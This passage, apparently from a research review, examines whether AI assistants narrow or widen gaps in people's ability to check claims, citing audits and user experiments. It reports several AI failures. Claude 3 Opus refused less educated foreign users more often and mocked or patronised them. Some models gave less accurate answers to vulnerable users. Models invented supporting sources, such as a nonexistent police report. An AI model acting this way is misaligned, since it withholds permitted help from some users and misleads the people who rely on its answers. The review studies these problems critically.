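Two people could also ask the same question in the same language and get different answers because the model knows something about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question and varied the person's education, command of English and country of origin. For comparison, they also asked every question without a biography. The questions came from the standard tests TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and SciQ, from which they took 1,000 science exam questions.

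On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers of English. On SciQ, the models did better overall and the differences were smaller. Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's slight drop could have been due to chance. The largest drops came when the biography described someone who was both less educated and a non-native speaker. Country mattered less for highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 answered about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

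The refusals came mainly from Claude 3 Opus, which declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users slightly less often than when there was no biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users and in fewer than 1 percent of its replies to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers about topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

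Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that hardly anyone begins a question with a paragraph about their schooling and their village, and that the biographies, most of which a language model wrote, were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. But they point out that assistants have since gained memory features, which store details from earlier conversations and use them to tailor later answers. ChatGPT's memory could hold the same facts as an invented biography even if the user never stated them together. The experiment does not show whether a few remembered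 details have the same effect as an explicit biography.

The results are also older than recent coverage suggests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published them in January 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* then described the three models as leading, but companies had already replaced all of them.

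The closest follow-up on newer models found a more complicated pattern. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts, the user identified himself as Black, White or Singaporean. In others, he said nothing about himself but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard American English.

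Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete about 29 percent of the sentences for the user who said he was Black, compared with 4 percent for the user who wrote standard English and gave no biography. But it also failed about 19 percent of the time, on average, for users who said they were White or Singaporean, based on the counts that Haq and Saldías report. Almost all of these failures were replies such as a request for the full prompt, and only 2 percent were outright refusals on policy grounds. Much of the effect may therefore come from a small model handling any introduction poorly, with additional failures for the Black user. Dialect did not have a similar effect, as Gemma failed about 5 percent of the time for African American Vernacular English and less than 1 percent for Singlish.

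Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts themselves, and each contained only a sentence or so of dialect. They measured an answer's quality by how closely it resembled the Wikipedia text, not by whether it was true, and the groups' scores differed by about one point out of 100. Their experiment supports the idea that a stated identity can change an answer, but it does not test whether less educated people get more falsehoods.

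The effect does not always favor better-educated people. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well two models predicted drug side effects for patients with different social backgrounds. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model trained on medical text, was more accurate for people with little education or unstable housing than for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites several other studies in which factual accuracy or reasoning varied with the user's stated or inferred identity. These findings are a good reason to test each new assistant for such effects, but they do not support a fixed estimate of how much worse *a* is for less educated people.

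### How accurate current assistants are

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested assistants that the public uses. The US broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web.

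The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by correcting the falsehood, analysed the premise or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots pointed out the false premise. Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT routine, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

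NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, using a looser standard for both, and found that the chatbots failed less often. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A search page could pass with one good link among several bad ones, although the user would still have had to pick it out, and Aslett and colleagues found that many Google users don't. The looser standard also let Meta AI pass when it attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. A hurried reader would probably have believed the story.

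The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Americans who don't use chatbots tend to be older and poorer, so they may get only the less accurate form of AI help, though the accuracy gap is smaller for those who use Google. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Users rarely click on those sources, so few would notice.

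Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still offered useful context and links. Every story in the test was also false, so the test could not measure the ability to tell true stories from false ones.

All the questions were also in English. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered the same questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, where governments have more control over the text that models learn from. The choice of assistant also matters. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time. People who live under heavy censorship may therefore get the least reliable help with checking claims, even though they most need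 an independent check.

Assistants remain weak at checking images and video. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors over five months when its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about claims they were investigating. Most of the errors involved images or video. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published its article about the clip. Several models identified a video of a September 2025 march as showing one in May 2026.

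Full Fact does not say how many answers it collected, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also used the models through their developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently. Still, the examples suggest that people who can run a reverse image search keep an advantage. They can often find a video's original date, as fact-checkers did with the clip of Amish buggies, while people who only ask a chatbot may get a confident wrong answer.

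### Why the tests disagree

Depending on the test, assistants appear to be right almost always, three quarters of the time, or barely more often than chance. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest scores. The Stanford-led team gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

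DeVerna and colleagues report macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of the claims deserving that rating that received it. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Someone who picked ratings at random would score at most about 0.17. Standard models without web search scored between 0.1 and 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average.

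Much of this poor result comes from the rating scale. Hoes and colleagues, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, tested GPT-3 on PolitiFact claims in 2023. The model was right nearly 70 percent of the time when it only had to separate true from false. On the six-point scale, it correctly labelled 47 percent of the "Mostly True" claims and 10 percent of the "True" ones. Newer models also disagree on fine distinctions. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper by a company that runs a fact-checking platform, found that five leading models gave differing ratings to 63 percent of about 1,000 claims on a five-point scale. Confusing two neighbouring ratings usually does a user little harm, but it counts as an error or a disagreement just as calling a false claim true does.

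Retrieval makes an even larger difference. With web search, GPT-4o's score rose from about 0.27 to 0.77, and 46 percent of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search than without it and almost never cited a source. When DeVerna and colleagues instead gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score reached 0.90. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, presents this as evidence that models need access to the right information more than better reasoning.

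That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to from the numbers. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 96 percent of the time the right summary was among the first three the system retrieved. A model could score well by matching the claim to its summary and copying the verdict. The same caution applies to the near-perfect scores Coelho and colleagues obtained by supplying the correct article. Both experiments measured how well an assistant handles claims that somebody has already checked.

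This also helps explain why web search looks harmful in one audit and helpful in another. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compared chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, a period in which they gained live web search. Their non-response rate fell from 31 percent to zero, but they repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, almost twice as often as before. NewsGuard tests falsehoods circulating in the news, so a search may turn up the sites that spread them, including some that propagandists set up for that purpose. By contrast, PolitiFact's claims went back as far as 2007, and every one had a fact-check online. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Aslett and colleagues found the same problem, known as data voids, with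 search engines.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* cites an estimate that more than 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide publish a total of only about 110,000 fact-checks a year. A rumour that spreads in one district, or in a language with few journalists, may never get one.

The age of the models explains some of the remaining disagreement. Coelho and colleagues tested models from 2024, and DeVerna and colleagues used models available by early 2025. Newer models have since replaced them all. Even among the errors Full Fact reported in 2026, many came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. NPR's result is more recent and more encouraging, but comparing it with NewsGuard's 35 percent doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different questions and scoring rules. NPR's test also did not compare regions, languages or users. The differences measured on older models have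 probably shrunk most for claims that journalists cover well, because a better search tool can find their reports, and least for claims that nobody has investigated.

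## Experiments on who judges claims better with an assistant at hand

Audits measure how often an assistant is right, but users still have to decide whether to believe it. To learn how an assistant affects the verification gap, researchers need to compare how accurately people from different groups judge claims with and without it. Very few claim-checking experiments make this comparison across education levels. Most report one average for all participants, and those that compare groups usually divide participants by politics.

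### Education and the CANDY study

The most direct evidence comes from a small study in China. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 true and false claims, mainly from Chinese websites that debunk rumours, and had 48 people judge 140 of them. The participants were elementary school, middle school, undergraduate and master's students, 12 at each level. Within each level, three worked alone, three could use the search engine Baidu, three GPT-4o, and three GPT-4o with web search.

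Half of the claims dated from before GPT-4o's training data ended in November 2023, and half from after. The table gives the percentage of claims that the least and most educated groups judged correctly. The other two groups scored between them in every condition.

| Help available | Older claims: elementary / master's | Gap | Newer claims: elementary / master's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 / 73.0 | 14.7 | 61.7 / 72.7 | 11.0 |
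| Baidu | 68.7 / 85.7 | 17.0 | 72.3 / 82.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 / 85.0 | 5.7 | 74.3 / 82.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 81.0 / 87.7 | 6.7 | 76.7 / 86.7 | 10.0 |

On the older claims, master's students did about equally well with Baidu and with GPT-4o. Elementary school students gained 10 points from Baidu and 21 from GPT-4o. Baidu slightly widened the gap between the two groups, while GPT-4o cut it by more than half.

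On the newer claims, the gap barely narrowed. It shrank by 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by 1.0 with GPT-4o and web search. But inequality grew when measured by the ratio of error rates. The elementary school students made 1.4 times as many errors as the master's students when working alone, and 1.75 times as many with GPT-4o and web search, although both groups made far fewer errors than they did alone.

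A likely reason is that the groups relied on the assistant differently. GPT-4o on its own judged 78 percent of the older claims correctly and 71 percent of the newer ones. The elementary school students who used it scored 79.3 and 74.3 percent. Their scores were close to the model's and also fell on the newer claims, which suggests that they mostly adopted its verdicts. The master's students scored 7 points above the model on older claims and almost 12 points above it on newer ones. They also did much better than master's students working alone, so they must have accepted many of the model's correct verdicts while rejecting some of its wrong ones.

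This appropriate reliance may have differed widely between the groups, by a rough calculation that assumes the model's mistakes were unrelated to the students'. On older claims, elementary school students who always knew whether to trust the model or themselves would have scored about 91 percent, and master's students about 94 percent. The elementary school students' actual score covered a tenth of the gap between the model's score and their maximum, and the master's students' score covered more than two-fifths. On newer claims, the shares were about 18 and 55 percent. A score close to the model's does not prove that the younger students copied it, but other researchers could count how often each group followed a wrong verdict, because Guo and colleagues included the roughly 7,000 individual judgments in their data set.

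Some of the models' mistakes were hard to catch without outside knowledge. One claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model rated this as true, citing a police report and confirmation from the local government, but the police had found that no such case existed. Guo and colleagues classified flawed explanations from 11 models, and 35 percent of those with a wrong verdict fell into this category of invented support.

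A user who asks whether an event happened may get a more accurate answer than one who pastes in the claim as a statement. When the researchers turned claims that had previously led to errors into questions, GPT-4o's fabrication rate fell to 14 percent. Aslett and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who pasted headlines into Google.

The human study is far too small to settle any of this. Each cell of the table averages only three people, so replacing one of them with someone who scores nine points higher would raise the average by three points. Even if all 210 judgments behind each figure were independent, the nine-point narrowing on older claims would have a standard error of about six points, and differences between individuals probably make the real uncertainty larger. The changes on newer claims could easily be due to chance.

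Guo and colleagues write that people with GPT-4o "consistently" outperformed people with web search, but their figures contain two exceptions. Master's students did slightly better with Baidu on older claims (85.7 against 85.0 percent), and so did undergraduates on newer ones (79.7 against 78.7 percent). The sample is too small for differences of a point or less to show that search is better for educated people.

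It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects education. Guo and colleagues describe the least educated participants as elementary school students. If they were children, they differed from the master's students in age and experience as well as schooling, and adults who left school early might use an assistant differently. The choice of claims probably also favored search, because many of the Chinese claims came from sites that had already published a correction, which a search could find. Baidu raised every group's accuracy by 7 to 13 points, whereas searching often increased belief in false articles in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

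*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment on a different kind of task, found a clearer narrowing of the gap between more and less educated participants. Participants had to identify the root cause of a problem in a work task. Without an AI assistant, 49.5 percent of the less educated participants and 64.7 percent of the more educated ones found it. With the assistant, 84.1 and 88.1 percent did, so the gap fell from 15.2 points to 4.0, and the difference in gains was statistically significant. The less educated group also improved more in the writing and content of its work.

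These results show that an assistant can greatly narrow the gap between people with different schooling, which makes the pattern on CANDY's older claims more believable. They are weaker evidence about checking rumours, because an assistant that is good at diagnosing a problem at work may still have little information about an event that happened yesterday. CANDY's narrowing was also weakest on claims that were not in the model's training data.

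### Effects on the average user

An assistant can also fail to help the average person, even when it catches nearly every falsehood. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 participants chosen to represent the US population. One group had no fact checks, another saw fact checks written by people, a third always saw ChatGPT's assessment, and a fourth could click a button to see it. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it.

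The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave no definite verdict on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and gave no definite verdict on 13, often replying that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. Overall, it was right on 21 of the 40 headlines.

People who always saw these assessments were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no fact checks. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Discernment also barely changed for people who could choose when to see ChatGPT's assessment. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines.

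ChatGPT's errors and uncertainty made participants' beliefs less accurate. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by almost 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points. Participants may have taken its uncertainty as a sign that the story was plausible. But ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the size of this effect could depend heavily on those two stories.

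About half of the participants who could choose whether to open the assessments opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly labelled a false headline as false, people who opened the assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. Participants may have opened more assessments for stories they were already inclined to believe, so this difference doesn't show that the correct assessments misled them.

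These results are out of date as a measure of what assistants can do. GPT-3.5 had no live web search in the experiment, and its main weakness was failing to recognise recent true news, which a search can often confirm. The experiment still shows why tests of assistants should include true headlines as well as false ones. A test with only false headlines would have scored ChatGPT at 90 percent and would not have revealed why it failed to help.

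*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found larger benefits in trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again.

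Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. The result held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The UK government's AI Security Institute cautions in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that the trials used a handful of models in short sessions. Participants also researched broad topics rather than checking one suspicious claim, which may have led them to better material than searching for a rumour would have.

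Chatbots and search engines could produce equal average gains but still affect the gap between weaker and stronger checkers differently. For example, chatbots could narrow it by helping weaker checkers more, while search engines widen it by helping stronger ones more. The average result doesn't rule out this pattern or its opposite.

In another experiment, according to Jaidka and colleagues, Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) gave 894 people in the United States and India the same political information, either through a chatbot or as a static list. The chatbot users reported more confidence and thought they had learned more, but they judged claims worse, scoring lower on discernment. Because the content was the same, the conversation must have made the difference. People who feel well informed have less reason to keep checking, so users may find this kind of error hard to notice.

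Jaidka and Furniturewala also warn that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. This is a different kind of inequality from differences in how accurately people judge claims.

Conversation with a chatbot can also lower people's confidence. Jaidka and colleagues later ran a test in three countries of a chatbot that questioned people about misleading image captions. It produced a small immediate gain in discernment and made Indian participants less confident. They suggest that the effect on confidence differed because this chatbot confronted people with evidence against a claim, while the earlier one summarised information for them.

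Explanations from a chatbot can also save time without making people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims with help from either ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia. The ChatGPT group was faster and about equally accurate overall, but explanations lowered people's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong. Similar overall accuracy can therefore include gains on some claims and losses on others. The losses would fall mainly on weaker checkers if they are less likely to recognise the bad explanations.

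### Political differences in response

Researchers have studied differences by politics more often than by education, partly because many people see human fact-checkers as biased. If one side ignores corrections, an assistant could widen the gap in accuracy between political groups even if it gave everyone the same answers.

*AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, from the University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business, describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. One of the researchers, Jason Thatcher, works at the school. Participants saw true and false posts on topics such as vaccines, climate change and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI system, a person or nobody had checked each post, and whether it appeared to come from a reputable source.

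AI fact checks generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and put more weight on the source's reputation. The headline overstates the finding, because an AI fact check can work for conservatives without working better than a human one. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust people because people are familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology.

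A study of Republicans alone points the other way. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) showed 1,450 Republicans invented social media posts that endorsed real, mostly false statements by Donald Trump. Some posts carried a label from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more reliably than fact-checkers' labels, which had no reliable effect.

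The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The Colorado study measured belief and used news from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Hegemann measured whether people reacted to, reposted or commented on a post, which they may do without believing it. Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, and considers the question worth revisiting now that many people use AI every day.

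Neither study shows whether AI checks narrow a political gap. Hegemann's sample included no Democrats. The effects were also small. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5 percent. And people in both studies saw a label, while users of an assistant can ask it questions and argue with it.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested conversations with two chatbots they built from GPT-5.1, one instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. The left-leaning chatbot drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source where possible.

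The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline at least once and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used two chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one of the two. The table shows the average change in trust after a chatbot gave a correct or incorrect verdict.

| Headline and verdict | Both chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
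|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A correct verdict moved users' trust in headlines in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics differed from theirs. The difference mattered mainly for true headlines that favored the other side, which gained less trust when confirmed by a chatbot users saw as politically distant than by a more moderate one. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such effect.

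Wrong verdicts also persuaded people. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. People were more resistant when a chatbot called a false headline true, but on average they still moved toward believing it. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, whether the headline was true or false. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, by contrast, hedging raised belief in false headlines. The results may differ because a plain label of "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning than a remark that something is possible.

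The chatbots were right much more often than GPT-3.5 had been. The left-leaning one correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and 90 to 91 percent of false ones, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent of true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of false ones. Both had access to professional fact checks, so a chatbot that relied only on partisan outlets would probably do worse.

When people could choose, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The two groups can therefore end up with assistants of different accuracy because of their political preferences, though the difference here was small. At the midpoint of each reported range, liberals would have received correct verdicts about two percentage points more often than conservatives.

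A partisan difference in trust also appeared after people used the chatbot they had chosen. Liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. Afterwards, trust had risen in both groups, but apparently more among liberals, and conservatives trusted the headlines less than liberals did even when the chatbot had correctly identified them as true. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives may have distrusted the fact-checking sites that the chatbots cited. The difference was small, and it concerns trust in true news rather than how many claims people judged correctly.

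The design may exaggerate how much people's beliefs changed. Everyone rated a headline, read a verdict on it and rated it again a few minutes later. No comparison group gave a second rating without using a chatbot. Some participants may have adjusted their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. This is less likely to explain differences between political groups, since both groups followed the same procedure.

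### Literacy, trust and prior knowledge

Few experiments report whether skill with digital tools changes how much people benefit from an assistant. The closest is a study by Yazan and colleagues, whose chatbot gave wrong answers half the time. They asked each participant six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed an answer prepared with GPT-4.1. Participants also rated their own familiarity with AI and chatbots, which the researchers call chatbot literacy.

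When the chatbot was wrong, a participant whose literacy was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly, with other measured factors held constant. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no clear difference. In the simple model, the stronger group has this same advantage if it can spot wrong verdicts. The advantage matters a great deal when the assistant is wrong half the time, and much less when it is wrong one time in ten.

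Each additional standard deviation of trust in chatbots multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by 0.7 when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out in the experiment. With a more accurate assistant, trusting users should answer more questions correctly than others, though they would still be the most likely to be misled by its remaining errors. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

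Feeling familiar with a topic did not protect people from the chatbot's errors either. People who considered themselves familiar with the topic agreed with the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. A plausible answer may have seemed to confirm something they half remembered. This complicates the expectation, dating back to Tichenor and colleagues, that prior knowledge helps people learn from a new source. Actual knowledge probably does help, but the experiment measured only how familiar people felt.

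Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, but looking at ordinary websites did not. The questions probably put web search at a disadvantage. Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so people who looked online could easily find the same mistake. Participants also chose what to consult, and those who opened a second AI tool may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

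*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, measured prior knowledge of the claims themselves. Participants saw eight real claims and reported whether they had come across each one before and whether they were confident they knew if it was true. Their familiarity did not appear to change the main results, but with only eight claims, the experiment may have missed modest differences between people who knew a lot and people who knew little.

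Of these experiments, only CANDY reports accuracy for each level of education both with and without an assistant, with three people per cell. The evidence on age is weaker still. Yazan and colleagues recorded age and education but left both out of their statistical models because they overlapped with other measures. Two-thirds of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample included relatively few of the less educated people an assistant would need to help to narrow the gap.

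Other researchers include education only as a control. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that AI assistance helped people tell scam messages from genuine ones, and that the benefit stayed about the same after adjusting for participants' backgrounds. This adjustment makes it less likely that differences in background between the assisted and unassisted groups produced the result, but it does not show whether graduates and non-graduates benefited equally. That would require estimating the assistant's effect separately for each group.

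The scam experiment also shows why a gap is hard to measure with easy claims. Participants without help already recognised 94 to 99 percent of scams involving false authority, investments or romance, so the assistant could hardly improve scores. It helped most clearly with job scams. In the authority scenario, where AI help had no significant effect, university graduates were 7.7 percent more accurate than others, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

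Few experiments compare groups, probably partly because of the cost. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves by education and compare the assistant's effect in each, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall average effect, so they need four times as many participants for the same precision. An experiment with 700 people, enough to detect a moderate average benefit, would need 2,800 to estimate the difference in benefit between the two groups as precisely.

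## Experiments on what users can do once the assistant is gone

To measure the unaided gap, researchers have to take the assistant away and test people again. Three studies from 2026 did this with claims or news items. In all three, people were more accurate with help but no better at judging new material later without it.

### How to test for transfer

The retest can repeat the claims that people checked with the assistant, use new ones, or both. Repeated claims show whether people remember the corrections, but only new claims test whether they can apply what they learned to other claims, because a person can remember that a story was false without knowing how anyone found out.

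Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that a test of transfer also needs a delay, so that a short-lived boost does not pass for learning, and at least one comparison group. The effect of practising with an assistant is then a difference between groups:

Transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with the assistant − later unaided accuracy after the comparison activity

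How much an assistant appears to teach its users depends on whom they are compared with. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with an assistant later score 70 percent alone, people who practised checking without AI also score 70 percent, and people who did something unrelated score 60 percent. The first group learned something, but no more than they would have from ordinary practice. If they also score 20 points higher with the assistant switched on, Trattner calls the pattern "verification on loan" relative to ordinary practice, because the extra accuracy disappears when the assistant is switched off.

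A low score after using an assistant does not by itself show that anyone got worse. People who practised alone may have improved more. If the earlier and later tests use different claims, the later claims may also have been harder.

### A month of discussing news with GPT-4o

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. The participants judged news headlines paired with images, half of them real and half AI-generated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with instructions to persuade people of the right answer.

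Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. The chatbot was unusually reliable because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the drop was on fake items. Participants probably did not just become more willing to call everything real, since that should have raised their accuracy on real items, which barely changed.

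Participants took the week-four test right after using the chatbot again, although Jaidka and colleagues describe its result as a decline measured four weeks later without the system. Participants' judgments at the start of each later session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot, are a better guide to what they retained. Accuracy on those judgments was 3.4 points higher in week two than at the outset and 6.8 points lower in week four, but chance could explain either change. The 95 percent confidence interval for week four runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

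Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group that judged the same items over the same month without a chatbot. The 15.3-point fall could therefore have other explanations. Participants judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session, and they may have put in less effort once the task was familiar. The later sessions may also have contained harder fakes. Dropouts can't explain the trend, because the same 67 people supplied the data for all three sessions, but people who stay for a month may differ from those who leave.

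Participants were poor judges of their own learning. Eighteen of the 67 at first doubted that the chatbot had taught them anything but had more confidence in it by week four. One of them said that it had taught them to compare sources. Yet the group as a whole had not become better at judging items without the chatbot.

### Althea and the people who searched for themselves

Churina and colleagues ran a stronger test of Althea, their fact-checking system built on the 2025 model gpt-oss-120b. They randomly assigned 640 US adults to three groups. The first received a finished verdict with supporting evidence. The second explored the evidence with guidance. They chose steps such as checking the source or looking up professional fact-checks, and gave a provisional judgment after each step. The third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, showed them each claim and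 its source, and asked them to check it with whatever websites or tools they would normally use.

Ten days later, participants judged five new claims, and the three original groups also rejudged five old ones. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Group | First session | Ten days later, old claims | Ten days later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished verdict | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
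| Guided exploration | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Self-directed search | 73.2 | – | 77.1 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |

Part of the correction was still there ten days later. Among people who returned, the two Althea groups' lead over the news readers fell from 26 or 27 points in the first session to 8 or 9 points on the same claims, and they had no lead on new claims. This is the best evidence in the three studies that help with checking does not transfer, because the researchers assigned these groups at random and 67 to 75 percent of each returned.

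The published test statistics imply a standard error of about four points for each comparison with the news readers, so a modest real effect, such as a benefit or loss of five points, could have gone undetected.

Guided exploration seems to have encouraged checking without improving accuracy. Ten days later, this group showed the largest lasting increase in the use of checking strategies, such as examining the source or comparing perspectives, but it judged new claims no more accurately than the other groups. The Althea groups' confidence in their judgments of the old claims had also dropped to about the level of the news readers, so the system did not leave them overconfident.

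The most striking figure is the 77.1 percent for people who had searched for themselves. Churina and colleagues attribute it to the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when somebody presents it to them. If they are right, an hour spent checking claims alone helps people more in the long run than an hour with an assistant. But the comparison has several weaknesses.

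The researchers recruited the self-searchers later, so the two samples may differ in ways nobody measured, although they were similar in age, gender, education and party. Only 45.8 percent of the self-searchers returned, and those who did were slightly better educated and richer than those who didn't. To check how much dropout could matter, the researchers removed about the top third of the group's scores, as if the missing people had all been weak performers. The average fell to between 63 and 67 percent, which was still higher than in the other groups but no longer significantly so. To erase the advantage, the missing people would have had to average between 43 and 48 percent on the new claims. They had scored 71 percent in the first session, so dropout probably explains some of the advantage but not all.

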